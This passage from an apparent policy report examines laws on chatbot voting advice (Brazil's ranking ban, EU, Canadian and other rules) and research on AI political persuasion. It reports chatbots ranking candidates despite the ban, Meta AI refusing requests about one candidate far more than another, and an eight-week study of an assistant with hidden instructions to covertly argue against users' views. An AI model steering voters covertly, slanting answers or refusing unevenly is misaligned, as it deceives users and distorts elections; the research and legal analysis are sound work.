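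The ban also applies whether or not the company meant to help anyone. American campaign-finance law would probably excuse a political lean that emerged by accident in training, but in Brazil the reply itself breaks the rule. The same rules give ordinary voters much more freedom. The court may limit an identifiable voter's online posts only if they attack someone's honour or image or spread known falsehoods. A Brazilian may therefore tell thousands of followers to vote for a candidate, which a chatbot may not do even when a user asks.

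Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the text, said its purpose was to stop algorithms from interfering in how people decide their vote. That is a good reason to forbid unprompted endorsements, but a weaker one to forbid matched recommendations, where the voter has chosen to use the algorithm. Erikson objects that the ban neglects chatbots' ability to engage voters at their own level of knowledge and interest. The loss is probably greatest in elections for Congress, where a voter may have to choose among hundreds of candidates for federal deputy.

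#### Sanctions

The new paragraph does not specify a penalty. Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the changes were not measures to threaten and punish people taking part in the election. Diogo Rais, a Brazilian election lawyer, told the news agency AFP that the court could impose a daily fine, though the amount is not fixed in advance and a company could challenge it.

The court has a more direct sanction against only two companies, Meta and the video app Kwai, according to Bahia Notícias' *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE*, a reprint of a report in the newspaper Folha. Both companies sell election advertising, and the court can withdraw their permission to do so. OpenAI, Google and xAI have no such permission. The court is also short of staff, so enforcement depends largely on parties and prosecutors bringing cases.

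Anyone who sues must first prove what the chatbot told a voter in private. The resolution lets judges shift the burden of proof to the defendant in some cases about AI-generated material, but article 28 is not among the provisions it lists for this.

### Did the chatbots obey?

Weeks after the court adopted the ban, AFP asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini who the "best candidates for the 2026 elections" would be. All three ranked politicians, according to AFP's April report in The Star, *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). The longer version on Black Belt News Network quotes ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" that the "technically" best options were São Paulo governor Tarcísio de Freitas, who had already ruled out running for president, and former Minas Gerais governor Romeu Zema.

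President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking a fourth term, ranked between second and fifth. The chatbots praised his experience and criticised his age. Flávio Bolsonaro, his main rival and the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, ranked last or did not appear.

OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT "not to favor candidates" and keeps refining its models. Google said that Gemini responds to users' prompts and that its answers don't necessarily reflect the company's views. Neither reply is a defence under the resolution, which forbids ranking candidates regardless of who asked for the ranking or whose view it reflects. AFP could not reach X, where users were publicly asking Grok which candidate to choose.

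The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) ran a more systematic test. In March, before the ban took effect, and again in May, it opened new free accounts with seven chatbots and put each question in a fresh conversation. The questions included whom to vote for as president, who would be the best governor of each of five states, and which presidential candidate was best on crime, health or the economy. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates:

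| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Ranking became more common after the court banned it, though the samples are small. The May percentages are consistent with 11 scored answers per chatbot, which would mean Grok improved by two answers.

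Meta AI accounts for most of the rise in the average. In March it complied best with the ban, blocking electoral questions, but by May it was listing or ranking contenders in every answer, often with a section on how to decide one's vote. In April Meta replaced the Llama model behind it with one from its new Muse line, and ITS Rio suggests that the switch may explain the change.

Because there was no settled case law to go by, ITS Rio counted any ranking of candidates, whatever the criterion, so its 78% figure includes answers that recommended no one. When asked who was the best candidate for president, Claude said it would not be appropriate to choose one, then went through the polls, starting with Lula's lead. Perplexity also said there was no single best candidate, but it cited Polymarket betting odds that put Flávio Bolsonaro ahead. Treating poll standings as a forbidden ranking fits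 the word "prioritise", but newspapers publish them every week of a campaign, and banning them would leave a chatbot very little to say about who is running.

Ordering candidates by their poll standing disadvantages those with low support. ITS Rio found that the chatbots rarely mentioned such candidates, including Samara Martins of the small Popular Unity party, so voters who had not heard of them would usually not learn from the chatbots that they were running.

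Later tests also found violations. *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026) reported in August that the campaign group Eko had found that chatbots made mistakes about the election and suggested candidates. The newspaper's own trial found differences between the platforms. Four days later, *MPF e TSE apertam o cerco contra desinformação por inteligência artificial* (Nogueira, 2026) reported that ITS Rio's research still showed the main chatbots breaking the election rules.

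### Enforcement before and after the Brazilian vote

The court's resolution requires internet companies to file compliance plans with measures for each rule, measurable indicators and deadlines. An order of 28 July, which set out the details, covered companies with more than 5 million users in Brazil, according to Sacchitiello (2026), in *TSE exige documentação de big techs sobre Eleições*. These companies could keep data about their AI confidential, as Jornal de Brasília's *TSE manda big techs explicarem moderação de conteúdo eleitoral* (2026) reported. That protects trade secrets but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a company's safeguards work.

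Eleven platforms filed plans with Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) that mentioned ways to avoid recommending votes (Mendes, 2026, *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA*). OpenAI, Google and X were among the companies that filed.

In July, four civil society groups, including Conectas and Article 19, asked the electoral prosecutor's office to sue over ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The office opened an inquiry and asked the companies behind those four chatbots, plus Claude and Perplexity, for a preliminary response to the published tests. On 27 August, less than six weeks before the first round of voting, it also asked the court to share what the court had learned in meetings with the companies. By early December, the inquiry had apparently led to no public ruling on voting recommendations.

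The court fined one AI company heavily for its chatbot's refusals and other failings, not for its recommendations. In October, between the two rounds of the presidential election, *Meta AI apresenta resultados diferentes em pedidos com Lula e Flávio* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Meta AI was blocking requests for images of Lula while producing artwork of Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta restricted such requests after journalists asked about them.

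Lula's coalition also complained in court that Meta was limiting the reach of its posts. The court ordered Meta to treat the two campaigns alike (Panho, 2026, *TSE ordena que Meta trate de forma igual campanhas*). Meta replied that it had complied (Panho, 2026, *O que a Meta disse ao TSE sobre suspeita de favorecimento*). Two days before the runoff, another judge gave X and Meta 24 hours to supply information about their use of AI, criteria for distributing posts, advertising and automatic translation (Mendes, 2026, *X e Meta têm 24h para esclarecer ao TSE suposto favorecimento*).

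After the election, the TSE fined Meta R$7.5 million in *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*, charging R$500,000 a day for three days and R$1 million a day for six. Meta's data showed that before the correction, its chatbot had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% about the other. The decision was unanimous, and the money goes to a public fund for political parties, not to Lula's party, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026).

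The court fined Meta for obeying its orders late and only in part, and for giving opaque information, some of it in a foreign language. It did not find that Meta had set out to help Bolsonaro. That would have required strong evidence of intent, which a fast procedure without expert witnesses could not supply. The orders rested on article 9-D, which gives internet companies a duty of care towards the integrity of elections, so the court didn't have to interpret the ban on recommendations. It remains unclear whether listing candidates in poll order breaks that ban.

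The Meta case still matters for voting advice because the easiest way to obey the ban is to make a chatbot refuse more questions, and Meta's figures show how uneven refusals can be. The case also shows what evidence a court needs. Journalists noticed the difference from a few requests, but only Meta could count the refusals across all its users. A party that wanted to sue over recommendations would need to have its proof ready before going to court, probably from a test like ITS Rio's.

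### Is a chatbot's reply political advertising in the EU?

No EU law forbids a chatbot from recommending a party, but three could impose duties on the company behind it. One is the regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025.

The regulation covers messages by or for a political actor, such as a party or candidate, and messages that are both likely and designed to influence how people vote. These are normally messages that someone pays for, produces in-house or spreads as part of an advertising campaign.

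Suppose a voter in Hamburg tells Mistral's Le Chat what she thinks about energy and rents, and it names the Greens as her best match. The Greens did not ask for the reply, nobody paid for it, and Mistral did not design it to move her vote towards them, so it is hard to see how the reply could be advertising. The same is true if Le Chat states a preference for the Greens because of a quirk in its training.

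An endorsement that Mistral's executives ordered is harder to classify. The company would have designed the reply to influence votes, and because the regulation also covers in-house production, it might apply even without a paying customer. Mistral could respond that the endorsement is an editorial opinion, which the regulation exempts unless someone has paid for it. But that exemption depends on editorial responsibility, so it raises the same difficulty as the American press exemption.

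If a party paid Mistral to recommend it, the regulation would clearly apply. The reply would need a label and information about who paid. Mistral also could not use what it knew about the voter's political opinions to target her, so it would be very hard to lawfully sell a recommendation that depends on them.

Erikson worries about paid influence of this kind because OpenAI has been testing advertisements in ChatGPT. But the regulation has led major platforms to stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and OpenAI bans it everywhere. A slanted reply that nobody paid for is therefore the more likely problem for European voters, and the regulation mostly doesn't apply to it.

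### Does the EU's AI Act treat chatbots as election tools?

The AI Act classifies the use of AI to influence an election's outcome or how people vote as "high-risk." It exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

Under the Act, a system belongs in the category only if its provider intends it for that use, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documentation. OpenAI and Anthropic present their chatbots as general assistants and train them to avoid taking sides, so ChatGPT and Claude probably don't become high-risk just because some users ask them how to vote.

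A tool built to give voting advice comes much closer than a general chatbot to counting as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Keus.nl, a Dutch voting aid built on Claude and since withdrawn, existed only to advise voters. Its founder could have argued that helping people find a party that fits them isn't the same as influencing them, but that argument seems weak to the extent that people use a voting aid because they want it to affect their choice. If the tool did count as high-risk, the duties would probably fall on the founder rather than Anthropic, because the Act treats someone who gives a general system a new high-risk purpose as its provider.

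Suppose a company advertises a neutral assistant but secretly instructs it to favour one party. The company wants to influence votes, but its advertising and manual would not show this. A regulator could argue that the secret instructions belong in the technical documentation and reveal the assistant's real purpose. If that argument failed, the Act would treat an honest voting aid more strictly than a covertly partisan chatbot.

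The Act permits systems in the high-risk category, but their providers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep records, arrange human oversight and register the system. The EU has postponed these duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the Act mainly affects ordinary conversations about voting by requiring providers to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI system.

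#### The Dutch regulator's position

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots and found that two parties dominated their recommendations. It warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent such use, a stricter position than the Act requires of general chatbots. This was only a request, so a company could ignore it without violating an order.

The appeal still has some legal weight, because a company strengthens its case that it does not intend to influence votes if it states in its terms that the chatbot is not for voting advice and trains the model not to give it. Advertising that voters rely on the chatbot would weaken that case.

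The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats political opinions as sensitive data, so a company needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent, to process them. Voters have to reveal these opinions for a chatbot to match them with a party. Data protection authorities can therefore act on how the company stores and reuses voters' answers, but not on which party the chatbot recommends.

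### Which chatbots does the Digital Services Act cover?

The Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. These services must assess and reduce risks to elections, undergo yearly independent audits and give researchers access to data.

Lawmakers wrote these categories with social networks and search engines in mind, so coverage depends on where a chatbot appears:

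| Where the voter asks | Are the election-risk duties likely to apply? |
|---|---|
| Grok inside X, or Meta AI inside Facebook or Instagram | Yes, as features of designated platforms |
| AI answers inside Google Search | Yes, as part of a designated search engine |
| ChatGPT with web search | Large enough, but the duties depend on designation |
| ChatGPT answering without a search | Unclear, because it neither searches the web nor publishes users' posts |
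| A small voting aid such as keus.nl | No, because it has too few users |

OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, far above the threshold. But whether the duties cover a recommendation to vote for the Greens could depend on whether ChatGPT used search to produce it, which a voter can't easily tell.

Where the duties apply, a platform must consider whether its chatbot's recommendations could distort an election and take reasonable steps if they could. The duties don't specify what the chatbot may answer, so the platform might stop it from naming parties, or keep the recommendations and test them for bias. In its 2024 election guidelines, the Commission suggested that platforms warn users that AI-generated answers may contain errors and direct them to official sources.

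Erikson sees the Act's audits as a model for regulating voting advice elsewhere. An auditor could find a pattern like the Dutch one without the government prescribing a correct answer for any voter. But the audits don't cover small specialised tools, which are the ones people use expressly to choose a party.

### Canada's placement-cost test

The Canada Elections Act limits what parties and candidates may spend and bars corporations and unions from contributing. Election advertisements must include a tagline naming whoever authorised them, and large online platforms must keep a public register of these advertisements.

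Elections Canada, which runs federal elections, applies these advertising rules to an online message only if it has, or would normally have, a "placement cost", meaning a charge for advertising space or for paid access to an audience. *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, explains how this leaves a gap for chatbots. A party has a placement cost if it pays a news site to display its chatbot but not if it puts the same chatbot on its own website, so a chatbot there needs no tagline and appears in no register.

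ChatGPT's replies fall outside the advertising rules even more clearly. When a voter in Halifax asks a question in OpenAI's own app, OpenAI pays nobody to place the answer, and companies don't normally pay for space in their own products. The result under this test is the same whether the answer is a neutral comparison or an outright endorsement.

Canada also regulates "partisan activities" by outside groups, and these rules could still cover an endorsement that a company had ordered. Groups must register once they have spent $500 on regulated activities. Lin argues that a personalised chatbot is more like a canvasser than an advertisement, and canvassing is already a partisan activity. On that view, an AI company that told its chatbot to promote a party during a campaign might have to register and count its costs. The rules should not apply to a matched recommendation, since the company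 would not have chosen a party to promote.

#### The Mila proposals

Lin's brief asks Elections Canada to close the gap mostly through new guidance. It was published after experiments in which short conversations with chatbots changed some voters' stated choices. The guidance would confirm that paying another site or platform to host or promote a political chatbot is a placement cost, just as the agency already treats paid posts by influencers as advertising. Paying an intermediary for each conversation with a voter would also be a placement cost.

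The brief's least convincing argument compares the computing cost of each conversation with the price of an advertising slot. An advertiser pays for a slot to reach an audience, whereas the computing cost covers producing the message. A party's website also costs slightly more to run with each visitor, but that doesn't make it an advertisement.

The spending proposals have a firmer basis, because campaigns must already report what they spend on designing, developing and distributing online communications, whether or not these count as advertising. Lin wants separate entries for chatbots. Suppose a party runs a chatbot on its own website for 180 days at an operating cost of $90,000, and an equivalent system would cost $60,000 to buy. If 40 of those days fall in the election period, the party would count $20,000 of the operating cost and the full $60,000 towards its spending limit, for a total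 of $80,000.

Closing some of the gap would require legislation. Canada's advertising rules apply only in the official pre-election and election periods, so Lin proposes a year-round duty for partisan chatbots to disclose that they are AI and who sponsors them. Sponsors would also have to keep written instructions listing what the chatbot may promote or oppose and which claims it must not make. These instructions would help investigators more than a register of individual messages, which could hardly capture a million different conversations.

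All of this applies to chatbots that parties, candidates or outside groups use to win votes. It would give the voter in Halifax no new protection if ChatGPT favoured a party by accident, because ChatGPT would have no political sponsor to disclose. The year-round duty might apply to an AI company that deliberately used its own chatbot for partisan persuasion, but the brief does not discuss that case. Canada's spending rules are still a sounder basis for regulating partisan chatbots than a ban like Brazil's, because Canadian courts have accepted spending limits as a justified restriction on political expression.

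### Britain, South Korea and Japan

None of these three countries appears to have a national rule written for chatbot voting advice, but each has older election rules that might apply.

In Britain, the Representation of the People Act 1983 limits what outsiders may spend to promote a particular candidate without the approval of the candidate's agent. The limit at the 2024 general election was £700 per constituency. If each reply cost a fifth of a penny in computing (an invented figure), a company could send 350,000 endorsements before reaching the limit, or nearly five for every voter in a typical constituency. It could reach the limit much sooner if it had to count engineers' time. The rule covers spending meant to get a candidate elected, so a chatbot that favours a candidate by accident, or recommends one based on a user's stated views, should not break it. Britain's broadcasting impartiality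 rules apply to licensed radio and television services, not to chatbots.

South Korea's law comes closest to Brazil's ban on ranking. Article 108-3 of its Public Official Election Act lets media outlets and many other organisations publish comparisons of candidates' policies, but forbids them to rank the candidates by score, position or grade. A newspaper whose chatbot gave every reader the same ranking would seriously risk breaking this rule. It is less clear whether the rule covers an AI company, or whether a private reply to one voter counts as publishing a comparison.

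Japan's Public Offices Election Act allows campaigning for a candidate only from the official start of the race until the day before the vote. If a company ordered its chatbot to urge votes for a candidate on polling day, prosecutors could argue that it was campaigning illegally. They would have a weaker case if the chatbot matched each user with a candidate, because the company wouldn't be promoting anyone in particular. The Act also bans publishing popularity polls that predict who will win, but a chatbot's own opinion is not a poll. The duty of political fairness in Japan's Broadcasting Act applies only to broadcasters.

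### The rules by jurisdiction

The table covers replies from a general-purpose chatbot that no party or candidate has paid for or helped plan. Only Brazil has a rule written for such replies, so the other entries are inferences from broader laws.

| Jurisdiction | Matched recommendation | Preference the company did not plan | Endorsement the company ordered | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | The electoral court's 2026 resolution, which names no specific penalty |
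| European Union | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Unclear | Advertising rules cover messages designed to influence votes; the largest platforms must also manage election risks |
| Canada | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Probably permitted, perhaps with a duty to register | No placement cost, but promoting a party may be a partisan activity |
| United Kingdom | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Permitted within spending limits | Limits on outside spending for a candidate |
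| South Korea | Unclear, especially if it ranks candidates | Unclear | Unclear | Ban on ranking candidates in published policy comparisons |
| Japan | Probably permitted | Probably permitted | Unclear; riskiest outside the campaign period | Limits on when people may campaign |

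## How many votes could one model move when millions ask it?

The case for strict rules on chatbot voting advice, such as Brazil's, is stronger if the advice changes many votes. On current evidence, one widely used model would probably move only hundreds of votes per million voters in a prominent two-candidate race. It could move thousands in a contest that voters know little about, and tens of thousands if many more people asked and the model consistently favoured one side. These estimates are rough because most experiments have tested chatbots that researchers told to persuade people, whereas ChatGPT and Claude don't normally try to persuade voters who ask for help.

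### Chatbots told to win votes

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). The researchers told the chatbots to be respectful, use facts and acknowledge the participant's views. The conversations had three rounds of messages and took about six minutes.

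*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that *Nature* published with the study, reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Voters who opposed that candidate moved the most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. But someone who moves from 90 to 86 on a scale where 100 is the strongest preference for Trump will still vote for him.

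The study's supplementary material is more useful here because the researchers also asked participants whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. According to Scientific American, they ran similar experiments before the 2025 national elections in Canada, with about 1,500 people, and Poland, with about 2,100. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's.

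| Candidate | Country | Extra share who would vote for the candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kamala Harris | United States | 3.1 |
| Donald Trump | United States | 2.2 |
| Mark Carney | Canada | 8.4 |
| Pierre Poilievre | Canada | 9.8 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski | Poland | 9.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki | Poland | 6.3 |

These gaps overstate one chatbot's effect because the rival's chatbot moved the comparison group in the opposite direction. Compared with their answers before the conversation, participants became 2.1 points more likely to choose Harris, 1.4 to choose Trump and 5.0 to choose Carney. For Poilievre the change was 7.2 points, but only 2.5 when the researchers told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence. Lin's policy brief for Mila puts the Canadian shifts at about 10 percentage points, which fits the table but is well above these before-and-after changes.

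Americans probably moved less because they had heard about both candidates for years. When the researchers tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs, opinions moved by more than ten points on the 0–100 scale.

About a third of the American effect on candidate preference remained a month later. If vote choice faded at the same rate, Harris's 2.1 points would have shrunk to 0.7. The chatbots also made people who already supported the chatbot's candidate slightly more likely to vote, by about 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale in the United States.

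Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but in all three countries those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims, even though the researchers had told them to stay factual. Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. That may have put some people on their guard and led others to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

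### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a companion study in *Science*, examined what makes AI models persuasive. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect, and a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 percentage points.

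The most persuasive models included the most information in their replies. A chatbot that combined every technique moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who had disagreed. But the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers warned that even groups with little computing power could train such a model and avoid the large developers' safeguards, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds*.

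Later experiments suggest why information matters so much. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite competitive debaters, who had time to research the issues and could win cash prizes. The chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human typing speed and message length, they made only about 12 claims and their advantage disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

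These gains also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the debaters and other human persuaders from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people better than campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. The experiment had 5,267 participants and covered immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. By contrast, the *Science* study found conversation clearly more persuasive than static messages, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The results may differ because a professional video is more persuasive than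 a page of text.

### Assistants with a lean or a hidden aim

Chatbots can shift opinions without being instructed to persuade. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports this effect from the ordinary summaries that chatbots write about historical events. The effect occurred even when the facts were right, according to Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026).

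Other researchers have deliberately slanted chatbots. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to change American defence spending. People whose chatbot framed the subject around particular values chose different budgets from those with a neutral chatbot, though neither kind used misinformation. GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection* reports that biased chatbots also swayed opinions in a University of Washington experiment with 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats. The experiment used obscure issues, such as covenant marriage, on which few people have firm views. None of these three studies measured votes for a candidate.

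The best evidence on a chatbot designed to inform voters comes from California. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher recruited 1,463 people before the November 2024 election and gave them either the official voter guide or a chatbot that used the guide to answer questions. Each participant studied one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes.

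BallotBot users did 18% better on questions that required reading deep into the guide, and answered them 10% faster. They were about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer. They spent 80% longer looking up a subject they cared about and were 73% more likely to explore other measures. A week later, without either tool, the two groups scored about the same.

BallotBot made voters better informed, at least briefly, but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted or on how they voted. The estimates for vote choice were imprecise, so the study can't rule out a shift of a few points, like those in the American and Canadian experiments.

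#### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that wanted to influence an election might slip its opinions into everyday conversations instead of arguing openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, with web search, voice and other familiar features. They gave people four weeks to get used to it.

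For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
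|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point change could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The hidden arguments appeared in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even after that change, 40% of the group never saw a hidden argument.

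The rarity of the hidden arguments was only part of the reason. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to make them heard more than twice as many as people whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views did not change more. The arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where the subject came up, the sentences that mentioned it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

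Users of the biased assistant rated it as slightly more biased than other users did theirs, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they used it about as much. Velez and colleagues expect even smaller effects in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views. A determined company could make its model argue more forcefully or train it to persuade, but that would make the bias easier for outsiders to detect.

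### A simple model of the votes at stake

Five numbers determine how many votes a chatbot's advice moves:

Net votes moved = V × a × d × b × p

V is the number of voters, and a is the share of them who ask the chatbot for advice. d is the share of those askers who get a directional answer, meaning one that favours a candidate. b is the net lean of those answers, so if 80% favour Alvarez and 20% favour Brandt, b is 0.6. p is the chance that a directional answer changes the voter's choice.

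Suppose a million people vote and 5% of them ask the model. Half of those 50,000 get an answer that favours one candidate, with 20,000 answers favouring Alvarez and 5,000 favouring Brandt. If one in 20 of these answers changes a vote, Alvarez gains 1,000 votes and Brandt gains 250, a net gain of 750 for Alvarez. If every changed vote comes from the rival, Alvarez's lead grows by 1,500, because each switch adds one vote to one candidate and takes one from the other. A vote from someone who would otherwise have stayed at home changes the lead by only one.

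| | Modest case | Extreme case | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, share who ask | 0.05 | 0.30 | The first is close to British survey results; the second is a guess |
| d, share who get a directional answer | 0.5 | 0.8 | Varies widely between chatbots and questions; the values are guesses |
| b, net lean | 0.6 | 0.8 | Guesses; audits measure lean for invented voters, not real ones |
| p, chance of changing a vote | 0.05 | 0.08 | Similar to Canadian results for chatbots told to persuade; guesses for ordinary ones |
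| Net votes moved per million | 750 | 15,360 | |
| Change in the margin | 1,500 | 30,720 | |

In the modest case, the chatbot could reverse the result only if Brandt would otherwise have won by fewer than 1,500 votes, or 0.15% of the total. In the extreme case, it could overturn a lead of about 3%.

Surveys give the best evidence for a. In one, 4.5% of British adults said they had used AI to help them choose, and in another, 7% of Scots did. Usage data give much lower figures. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026, in which only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But that is a share of conversations, not people. If someone has 200 conversations during a campaign, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a request, they have about a 2% chance of asking at least once.

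The value of d depends on the product. In one Brazilian test, chatbots ranked or prioritised candidates in 78% of their answers. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, but most users had presumably not asked for either.

The least certain input is p. If p is about 0.02, the American result for Harris, the modest case falls to 300 votes per million, or to 100 if only a third of the effect lasts until election day. But people who ask for advice may be much easier to move than paid participants. A voter filling out a ballot who has no idea whom to choose for county assessor may simply take the name the chatbot gives. If p were 0.5 in that race, the modest case would move 7,500 votes per million. No experiment here measured p for voters who had asked an ordinary assistant for a name.

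What people tell researchers may also differ from what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested chatbots with real petitions and found that the chatbots' effects on opinions could be unrelated to their effects on actions. Because ballots are secret, researchers usually have to rely on what voters say.

Hidden persuasion can also reach people who never ask about politics. Suppose 30% of a million voters use an assistant that secretly favours Alvarez, half of those users oppose her, and 1% of those opponents switch. That moves 1,500 votes, twice as many as in the modest case. However, the 1% comes from the experiment on basic income, where the true effect on the yes-or-no question may have been zero.

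### When everyone asks the same adviser

Much of the bad advice voters get from friends, relatives and local leaders cancels out, but bad advice from a single model may not. Suppose 10,000 voters each follow a different adviser, and each adviser tosses a coin to choose between Alvarez and Brandt. The winner's margin among these voters will typically be about 100 votes. If all 10,000 follow one adviser who tosses a single coin, the margin will be 10,000 votes.

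The first figure comes from counting each vote for Alvarez as +1 and each vote for Brandt as −1. The standard deviation of the total, which measures how far it typically lands from zero, is the square root of the number of independent votes, so 10,000 votes give a typical margin of 100. If the correlation between any two voters' advice is just 0.01, where 0 means no connection and 1 means the advice always matches, the typical margin rises to about 1,000.

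A small mistake in a model can produce such correlation. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a study of language models as voting aids, gives a hypothetical German example. If a model rates the centre-right CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than experts do, it will recommend the far-right AfD to more voters who oppose immigration. The mistake would affect every such voter who asked the model, whereas a human adviser's would affect only a few friends.

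Real chatbots don't name the same candidate to everyone, which weakens the effect. The table shows what happens to the 10,000 voters under different assumptions, again with invented numbers.

| Source of advice | Typical margin |
|---|---|
| 10,000 independent advisers, each choosing at random | 100 |
| One chatbot that matches voters to candidates, but always breaks ties for Alvarez | 1,000 |
| One chatbot that randomly names Alvarez in 60% of conversations | 2,000 |
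| Four equally popular chatbots, each always naming one randomly chosen candidate | 5,000 |
| One chatbot that always names the same candidate | 10,000 |

The second row assumes that 45% of voters clearly fit Alvarez, 45% clearly fit Brandt and 10% fit both equally well. Personalisation removes most of the danger because the chatbot directs the first group to Alvarez and the second to Brandt. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* also notes that a user's earlier conversations may influence the advice. That would make the advice vary more between users but not necessarily improve it, since a chatbot that has learned a user's politics may just repeat them.

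Random variation helps less. A chatbot that names Alvarez 60% of the time gives 6,000 voters Alvarez's name and 4,000 Brandt's, so it still favors Alvarez overall. Users who ask twice might notice that the answer is unstable, but few will bother.

Having several chatbots does little to limit their combined effect on votes if they all lean the same way. In the Japanese tests, competing companies' models favoured the same small party.

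The same lean can also affect many elections at once. If voters in 100 close races relied on different local advisers, the advisers' mistakes would probably help both parties about equally. But a model that slightly favoured one party everywhere could tip several of those races the same way, even if it changed few votes in any of them.

### Endorsements, search rankings and voting aids

Newspapers have long given thousands of readers the same advice. In a 2011 study of American endorsements, the economists Chun-Fang Chiang and Brian Knight found that readers discount predictable ones. They estimated that the New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore in 2000 raised his support among its readers by about half a percentage point, and that the Denver Post's less expected endorsement raised it by about three. In Britain, the political scientists Jonathan Ladd and Gabriel Lenz estimated that the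 newspapers that switched to Labour before the 1997 election persuaded between 10% and 25% of their readers.

Chatbots might resemble the Denver Post more than the New York Times, because people who think a chatbot is neutral have no reason to discount its choice. In an experiment DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a chatbot persuaded people less after a warning that it was biased against their party. Orchinik and Rand (2026) found in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that a short general warning also reduced AI persuasion.

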